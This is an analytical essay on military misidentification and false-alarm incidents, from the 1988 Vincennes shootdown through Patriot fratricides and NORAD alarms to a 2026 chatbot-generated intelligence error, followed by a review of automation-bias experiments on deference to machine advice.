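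The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner accurately from 47 nautical miles out. It could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. One operator labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as the airliner crossed the coast. Within about three minutes of takeoff, other crew members were calling it an F-14 fighter.

IFF transponders reply in several modes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, and flight 655 sent the same Mode III code, 6760, for the whole flight. But the ship's identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with code 1100. The crew had intelligence linking that code to Iranian F-14s.

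Fogarty traced the false reply to a setting on the supervisor's console. Once the supervisor had selected the airliner as it left the airfield, the console accepted replies only from a limited band of distances, called the range gate. The gate did not follow the aircraft unless the supervisor moved it by hand, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed near Bandar Abbas while the airliner flew on. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have answered the ship's query, and the console would have shown its reply as if it came from the airliner. The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II reply to flight 655.

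The reply appeared only once, but the F-14 label went onto the large screen that the senior officers were watching. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the screen still labelled the aircraft an F-14.

Vincennes first shared the airliner's track with other ships under the number 4474, which then changed to 4131. A few minutes later, an operator who selected 4474 got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away. Anyone still using the old number would have read that aircraft's height and speed, which could explain how the crew got false information. Fogarty found that the data link never gave two aircraft the same number at the same time, and concluded that no mix-up between tracks had occurred. But his finding about the data link doesn't quite settle whether someone used the old number.

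The data tapes show that Flight 655 climbed steadily, from 7,000 feet at 29 nautical miles from the ship to 9,200 feet at 22 miles and 12,950 feet at ten miles, when the ship fired its first missile. Yet after the airliner came within about 15 miles, the petty officer who relayed track information began calling out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

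Fogarty offered two explanations for the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending. The petty officer may have misread his display and called out the range, which was falling, as the altitude. Or, as two Navy medical officers suggested, he was so sure he was watching an attack that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The layout of the displays made both errors easier. The large screens couldn't show altitude, so an officer had to look down at a small readout on his own console. The senior air-defence officer had a readout directly in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain without checking it because he trusted the people who made it.

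The captain had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away but waited, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He fired at about ten miles under the rule on hostile intent. His reasons included the Mode II report, the supposed descent, the direct course, the unanswered warnings and an intelligence warning of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

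Without the two false reports, most of the remaining evidence that the aircraft was hostile is weak, because an airliner on that route would also have flown straight at the ship. The pilot's failure to answer the radio warnings is weak evidence too. Fogarty thought he probably wasn't listening to the civil distress frequency, since he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers. The calls on the military frequency addressed him as an "Iranian fighter" and then an "Iranian F-14". Even a pilot who heard the civil calls might not have realised they were meant for him.

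The crew's experience may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. In a combat centre's experience, an aircraft worth challenging was nearly always military. But ships mostly left airliners alone, and controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week, so airliners made up a much larger share of air traffic than of the aircraft challenged.

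The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft. Its captain judged it no threat because of its course relative to his ship, the lack of radar signals from it, what he knew of the F-14's ability to attack ships, and precedent. Some of his sailors identified it as an airliner and said they told an officer, who doesn't remember hearing it. The judgement was easier for Sides because the aircraft wasn't flying straight at it and it wasn't in a gunfight.

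Fogarty judged that the captain had acted prudently on what he was told and had fired within the rules of engagement, and he recommended no changes to those rules. He also thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own combat system. The reviewers above Fogarty disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

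### After the airliner fell

The ship reported that it had shot down an F-14. Crowe repeated the crew's errors in the first public account, saying that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the civil air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, published after Fogarty's report, explained that all three details were wrong. Such errors matter for escalation because governments have to decide how to respond in the first hours, when the crew's mistaken version may be the only one they have.

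Crowe argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the senior air-defence officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Iran did not respond with a military attack that widened the fighting. Two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire with Iraq, and in 1989 it took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996. The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, puts the compensation at $61.8 million, which the United States paid without admitting liability. Iran's restraint does not prove that such incidents are safe, because Iran was exhausted after eight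 years of war and a stronger government might have chosen differently.

### Patriot in 2003

A US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait on 22 March 2003, killing both men on board. People believed incorrect software output, whereas in the case of flight 655 they had misread a correct Aegis track. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) presents the findings of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry that reconstructed the accident.

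The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Patriot's software assigned that label using a track's flight profile and other features, including the absence of an IFF reply. The stored criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

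The software's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile also determined which rule applied. The battery's main job was to protect troops from missile attack, but its rules let it fire in self-defence, and an anti-radiation missile would have been heading for its own radar. The crew could therefore shoot without asking permission. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired after querying the track and getting no reply. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

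Several things could have broken this sequence:

- **The transponder.** The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power in a way that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, and it had worked.
- **The codes.** The battery could query the encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor. If the whole transponder had lost power, though, the right codes would have made no difference.
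- **The radio links.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- **The training.** Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats, with little on how to spot a false alarm.

According to FlightGlobal, the crew was newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and had seen the battery engage a real ballistic missile the day before. That success must have made the next alarm easier to believe.

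*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's inquiry blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", in line with existing procedures and rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

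Eleven days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If they all relied on similar radars and software, their agreement provided little extra evidence that the identification was right. Scharre's *Army of None* describes an officer ordering the launchers to be made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet, but the launchers fired because they were in automatic mode.

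Between those two losses, an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery's radar after his warning equipment indicated that it had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows on a small scale how one mistaken signal can lead forces to attack their own side.

### Trusting the system

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. Patriot's automatic mode was meant for heavy raids, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The panel also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It recommended giving operators more control.

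John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since its early years, doubted that more control would be enough. After the shootdowns, a senior Army general asked him to find out why the operators had been so inattentive and so ready to trust the machine. Hawley traced the problem to two decisions the Army had made long before the war. Engineers had automated one function after another without working out what the operators were then supposed to do. The Army had then trained the operators in fixed drills, which taught them to follow the system's prompts but not to judge when a prompt was wrong. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and the Army had not fixed the problem.

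The operator's remaining job was to watch a screen on which almost nothing happened for hours or days, and then to spot an error within a minute. Hawley argued that people are bad at this, however motivated they are. A veto is little use to an operator who doesn't know the system well enough to doubt it. Hawley wanted fewer, better-trained operators who understood how the software assigned its labels. That is expensive, and it conflicts with armies' aims because they automate partly to get by with less expertise.

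His explanation fits the Tornado case well, but it is based on a few accidents and his long experience with one weapon. Experiments on automation bias are a better way to measure how often people defer to a machine that is wrong.

### Later cases

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected a reply. A few hours later an air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 just after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved their mobile launcher without realigning it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the city's airport but seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message didn't reach the command centre. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the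 operator had ten seconds to decide.

His procedures forbade him to fire without approval, but he fired twice without it, and nothing in the launcher stopped him. The Patriot crew, by contrast, had followed a loose rule. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no sign that the attack was premeditated. It criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open that night and for not supporting its account with enough evidence. The misalignment explanation is plausible, but it comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles.

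In December 2024 USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. It had been defending its group against missiles and drones from Yemen, and its crew mistook jets returning to their carrier for more missiles. In a report released a year later, the Navy's investigators described faults in the equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft, poor teamwork, and too little training with the rest of the group. Unlike Fogarty in 1988, they concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information available to him.

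In March 2026 the US Air Force lost three F-15Es over Kuwait, and press reports attribute the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. If the reports are right, the case is a useful comparison with automated batteries, because a person in a cockpit made the mistake. It also complicates the idea that human errors stay isolated while software errors repeat, since one pilot would have made the same mistake three times. But press reports are much weaker evidence than an inquiry, and they don't establish what the pilot saw, what his controllers had told him or which rules he was under.

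### Comparing the causes

| Case | Where the error arose | What the crew believed | Rule | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Crew discounted accurate tracking | The fighter would fly past | Self-defence allowed, but not used | About 4 minutes from the fighter's turn to impact |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Misplaced range gate and false altitude reports; radar track correct | An F-14 was attacking | Self-defence against hostile intent | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
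| Tornado, 2003 | Broad software criteria and a failed transponder | A missile was homing in on their radar | Self-defence | About 1 minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Shared misidentification at two batteries and a command centre | An Iraqi missile was coming in | Missile defence | — |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned launcher and a lost message | Tehran was under attack | Approval required, but operator fired without it | 10 seconds, by Iran's account |
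| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty identification equipment and poor teamwork | Missiles were coming in | Self-defence | — |

The obvious lessons from these cases conflict. The Vincennes case seems to show that crews should trust recorded data over excited people, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted their system and killed two men. More time would probably have helped the Tornado, because the system was about to reclassify it, but the Stark's crew had more than an hour's warning and it did little for them. Stricter rules would have helped in Kuwait in 2003, but near Tehran the operator ignored a rule that was already in place.

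Several of the cases involved a missing or misleading IFF reply. Better transponders would help prevent attacks on friendly military aircraft, but not on airliners such as Flight 655, whose transponder was working properly.

### Why accident inquiries give no error rate

Investigators open an inquiry when something has gone badly wrong. They rarely reconstruct correct engagements, or the far more numerous occasions when a crew held fire on an ambiguous track. Without those cases, we can't estimate how often such failures occur, because six shootdowns and missed attacks could have come from sixty hard decisions or sixty thousand.

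Patriot's record in Iraq is a partial exception, because the Defense Science Board counted sorties and missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But if it engaged nine missiles and those two aircraft, 18% of its targets were friendly. The two rates differ so much because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. With only eleven targets, a standard 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure runs from about 2% to 52%, and it would apply only to another war with a similar mix of aircraft and missiles.

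Inquiries also differ in the evidence they could recover. Fogarty had excellent radar tapes, but the system didn't record what the captain and his senior officers had on their screens, and Iran didn't supply the airliner's flight recorder. Four people remembered the aircraft diving, and Fogarty could show that they were wrong only because the ship had logged the airliner's altitude second by second.

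Near misses get even less attention. In June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing in Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and almost collided with another airliner. The Fogarty report mentions this in a few lines, as background to the shootdown of flight 655. If the Navy had studied its 150 challenges that month as closely as it later studied the last seven minutes of flight 655, it could have begun to estimate how often crews misidentified an aircraft and stopped in time.

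## False warnings and mistaken attacks between rival states

In October 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published a count of doubtful alarms kept by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about things the warning system had picked up, and another 147, about one every four days, to decide whether something might be a threat. Nearly all of these led to no further action, but on a few occasions aircraft took off or bomber crews started their engines.

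### NORAD's alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Test data simulating an attack had entered the computer that ran the live displays. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off from bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Meanwhile, officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

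Engineers had designed the simulation to resemble a real attack, so studying the screens more closely would not have helped the officers. They needed information that had not passed through the same computer. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1981 that NORAD had been testing software on its live system because it had nowhere else to do so. NORAD later built a separate test centre.

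The false alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. One of NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages to the other command centres to show that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A computer chip worth 46 cents failed and began putting 2s among the zeros. Strategic Air Command's screens showed two incoming missiles, then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii. But the numbers kept changing and the command centres' screens did not match, while the satellites and radars again showed nothing. The fault came back three days later, while engineers were still looking for it. They then changed the test messages so they no longer looked like reports of an attack.

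Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, describes one of these alarms in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that the other sensors had detected no launches. Historians aren't sure which alarm this was, and Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story. If the story is accurate, nobody below the president's closest adviser had stopped the false report before it reached him.

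After newspapers reported the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the danger. A rival that sees bombers preparing to take off can't tell whether the cause is a faulty chip or a decision to attack.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 bunker near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

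Arab News gives the best known of Petrov's reasons, that a real American first strike would have involved hundreds or thousands of missiles, not five. In later interviews he added that he didn't trust the satellite system, which was new, and that the operators watching its optical images couldn't see a missile's exhaust. Ground radars had found nothing either, although that was weak evidence at first, because missiles from America would take several more minutes to rise above the radars' horizon. He said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even.

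Popular accounts tend to give Petrov more power than he had. Arab News credits him with preventing a retaliatory nuclear strike, but he had no authority to launch anything. His report went to officers who would have had to persuade the General Staff and then the political leadership. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single warning system. Russia has an interest in making that claim, but Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, also thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for the radars to confirm the attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but by his own account he telephoned them.

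Most of what the public knows about that night comes from Petrov and his former commander, Yuri Votintsev, who both spoke about it years later. No one has published the bunker's logs. Petrov told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, nobody above him would have contradicted him. He could not have known that, though an ill leader and a frightened General Staff might well have made a worse decision if they had received such a report. The safest conclusion is that he removed one of several steps towards a retaliatory strike, and that nobody knows how likely the remaining steps were.

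### Mistakes that involved real weapons

Less than four weeks earlier, on 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter had shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed over the Kamchatka peninsula and then the island of Sakhalin. The UN's civil aviation agency concluded in 1993 that the crew had probably left the autopilot holding a compass heading when it should have been following the programmed route. An American reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and Soviet commanders assumed that the airliner was another one.

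Soviet forces had about two hours to identify Korean Air Lines Flight 007 before they shot it down in 1983. Fighters failed to catch the airliner over Kamchatka, so by the time it reached Sakhalin, commanders were hurrying to stop it before it left Soviet airspace. Gennady Osipovich, the pilot who shot it down, later said that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civil type of aircraft, but that he didn't tell the controllers and they didn't ask. He fired warning bursts without tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew probably never saw them.

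The United States responded with condemnation and sanctions, and nobody retaliated with force. American leaders accused the Soviets of knowingly killing civilians, although US intelligence analysts soon concluded that Soviet commanders had probably believed they were shooting at a spy plane. The Soviet government first concealed the shootdown and then insisted that the flight had been spying. Both governments gave inaccurate public accounts, as the US Navy later did after the Vincennes shootdown.

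On 9 March 2022, India's air force accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. The missile came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, about seven minutes after Pakistani radar first detected it, and killed no one. India took two days to admit the launch publicly, and Pakistan complained that it had received no immediate warning even though the two militaries have a hotline. India later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure.

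Pakistan did not fire back. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistani forces had prepared to launch a similar missile but held off because their first assessment suggested something was wrong. A single missile with no warhead, on a quiet day, doesn't look much like the start of a war. If India and Pakistan had already been exchanging fire, the missile would have been much harder to dismiss, and if it had hit a crowded town, the Pakistani government would have been under great pressure to respond.

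On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing a senior US intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president also blamed Russia. Poland belongs to NATO, so the whole alliance would have had to consider whether to respond to a Russian attack. Poland put some units on higher readiness and consulted its allies. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders were saying that the missile was probably a stray Ukrainian interceptor, and the Associated Press withdrew its story.

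The case shows that even a defensive missile can cause a crisis if it misses its target and lands in a third country. NATO had been watching the airspace, and governments had a night to compare radar tracks before anyone had to make a decision.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report an analyst had produced with a chatbot. CNN published the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), and many other outlets repeated its account.

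The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that Special Operations Command Pacific, based in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and that the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

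The military began planning to intercept the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reports that two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war".

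The account rests on four anonymous sources. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), and US Central Command had no immediate comment (The Straits Times, 2026, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*). The many later articles rely on the same four sources, so they don't confirm the account, and some add mistakes. The Jerusalem Post says an analyst discovered the error, whereas Schuler, Ynetnews and a close Romanian retelling, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, say officials did. The headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* calls the supposed components "nuclear arms".

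CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and did not establish where it was going or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. TechRadar adds that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had made a mistake.

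Keating notes that CNN's account does not explain how officials found the error. The most important missing detail is why they rechecked the report. If a routine check of the sources before any boarding caught the error, the military's procedures worked, though uncomfortably late. But the next false report may go unnoticed if officials caught this one only because somebody happened to be suspicious.

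People approved every step. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, the recipients accepted the analyst's report, and the planners accepted that the ship was a proper target. All three decisions depended on one reading of the manifest, so they were not independent reviews. The second use of AI made things worse by making the chatbot's guess look like carefully sourced work, much as the large screen on Vincennes had done with the F-14 label.

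Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there were bad intelligence officers long before AI, who never explained how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. A 1993 case supports her first point. American intelligence claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck in and around the Gulf for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none.

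The Yinhe affair is also a reason to be careful with the claim that the 2026 report "almost started a war". China was furious in 1993 but did not fight. An armed boarding during a war is more dangerous than an inspection in port, because a frightened crew might resist or a Chinese warship might be nearby. But several more things would have had to go wrong to start a war, and the source who made the claim could not have known how Beijing would react.

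One of CNN's sources said the case was not isolated. According to Ynetnews, officials said that different parts of the military used different tools and that no single set of rules governed how to verify AI output before operational decisions. Veteran intelligence officials also said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so if thousands of analysts ask chatbots about ordinary cargo, even a low error rate could produce more false discoveries than real ones.

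Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the inspectors general to investigate. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they ask for standards that ensure no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error, which no standard can achieve. A more practical rule would make analysts mark which conclusions came from a chatbot and attach the original document, so the next reader could check the manifest in a few minutes.

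### The school in Minab

The senators also asked for an investigation of an American strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026. Arab News reports at least 168 deaths, most of them children, while the Azerbaijani news agency Report puts the toll at nearly 200. Report cites CNN's findings that commanders had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that early results of the inquiry pointed to old information in the target list.

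The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part. Keating writes that American forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, a system made by the company Palantir that combines battlefield data and helps identify targets. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. These facts make it plausible that Maven played a role but don't establish it, since an out-of-date target list could mislead a person working without AI just as easily.

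The two countries were at war, so the strike did not start a conflict by accident, but it is relevant here because nothing stopped it. In the NORAD cases, officers could check the warning against fresh readings from other sensors, but reviewers who all consult the same old record have no such check. One thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many teams work at once and the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on the school.

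### Restraint, survivorship and time

None of the false warnings led to a nuclear launch, and none of the mistaken uses of force from 1983 or 2022 led to a war. A hopeful explanation is that leaders have strong reasons to doubt an alarm, because answering a false one with nuclear weapons would start the war they fear. American duty officers, Pakistani commanders and Polish ministers, despite working under very different systems, all looked for more evidence instead of retaliating immediately. Iran also chose a court case over a military response after Vincennes, even though that attack was real.

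A list like this one is subject to survivorship bias. If the alarm of 1979 or 1983 had ended in a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it, so people studying past nuclear alarms will mostly find ones that ended well, whether the danger was small or large.

The record is also too short to prove much, even before any correction for survivorship. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war were p in every year, the chance of getting through all 77 would be:

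(1 − p)^77

If the risk of nuclear war were 4% a year, the chance of going 77 years without one would be about 4%, so a risk that high is hard to reconcile with what happened. At 1% a year the chance would be 46%, so the record is compatible with that risk, but there would still be a 54% chance of nuclear war over the next 77 years. The record is also weaker evidence against a high risk because a nuclear war would leave fewer historians to study it, though how much weaker depends on how many would survive.

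On 4 August 1964, two days after a real attack, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them again. There were almost certainly no boats. The commander on the scene soon cabled that bad weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts, but officials in Washington relied on signals intelligence that they had misread, and President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours. Within days, Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia. Johnson's advisers were already considering a wider war, so the false report probably sped up the escalation more than it caused it.

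This suggests that restraint depends on whether leaders want to be talked out of acting and whether someone has time to dissuade them. The 1979 alarm took six minutes to clear up, and the Przewodów incident took most of a night. Soviet commanders had two hours to identify flight 007 but wasted them. Time therefore helps only when people use it to consult a source that doesn't share the original error.

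One way automation could remove the safeguard of human judgment is by responding before anyone can question a warning. If Pakistan had connected its radars to software that returned fire by itself, nobody would have had time to ask why India had sent only one missile. No state is known to have built a fully automatic link of this kind for nuclear weapons, and in every incident that was contained, a person decided whether to retaliate.

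A false warning can also become harder to recognize even when officers have as much time to check it. Officers doubted the 1980 alarm partly because it looked absurd: the number of missiles kept changing, and different screens disagreed. Petrov found five missiles too few to be believable. A chatbot's mistake is more likely to be well written and to name a plausible cargo and destination. In spring 2026, the people reading one had aircraft in the air before anyone went back to check the manifest.

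## Wargames and experiments with people and with language models

Researchers can show the same false identification to hundreds of people and count how many accept it, which nobody can do with a real accident. They can also ask people or language models to play governments and observe how the players respond to an attack. These studies often fail to separate whether a decision-maker notices that an identification is wrong from whether it chooses to escalate once it believes it is under attack. Checking every radar label doesn't stop a government from overreacting to a real incident, and even a cautious government can act on a false label.

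### How often people accept a wrong identification

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine doesn't flag. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even with good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to identify aircraft. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail in a picture to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds and some of the aircraft's features were hard or impossible to see.

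In about eight rounds in nine, a "team member" recommended an identification after the participant answered, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

People switched 23% of the time. They deferred most often to an extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they deferred more to an AI than to a human. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

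But switching isn't always a mistake, since about half of the advice was right. Participants had also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would get 50%, so they had good reason to listen to a trained adviser. The switching rate therefore measures how willing people are to defer, not how often deferring leads to a mistake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring the mistakes. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey participants in 9.0%.

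Judging by the number of trials, these seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half in which the advice was right. The researchers also ran a regression on only the trials with wrong AI advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. It predicted rates of 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. These figures are more relevant to a false alarm.

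These rates may understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it couldn't mislead participants who had already picked the wrong answer. If first answers were right as often as during practice (52% for this younger public sample and 77% for the cadets), the public sample abandoned about 35% of its correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets abandoned about 11% of theirs.

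Cutting the rate of accepting false alarms from 18% to 8% helps, but it matters less if false alarms are common. In the peacetime example of a ship whose radar follows 10,000 aircraft, the software raised about ten false alarms. If a crew had an independent 18% chance of accepting each one, the chance of accepting at least one would be 86%. At 8%, it would still be 57%.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably explains the cadets' better results, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The regression adjusts for this, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. The researchers don't think the gap matters much, but it could account for some of the difference.

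The two groups appeared equally prone to algorithm aversion, rejecting correct AI advice in 45% and 44% of trials, but these figures seem too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, and even someone who was guessing would already agree with correct advice half of the time, so real rejections should make up no more than about a quarter of trials. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, so they seem to have counted people who were right from the start as rejecting advice they agreed with. They concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

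Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of flight 655 as a civilian airliner. But Aegis couldn't identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

The cadets responded to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. In the experiment, however, the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong just as often as the others, so the cadets' extra trust rested only on the description. A weapon can also pass many tests and still have a badly drawn target profile.

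### How the laboratory differs from a combat centre

Participants in these experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they had to change their minds to follow the machine when it disagreed. A Patriot operator sees the software's label first and must overrule it to disagree, which probably makes deference more common in combat than in the experiments.

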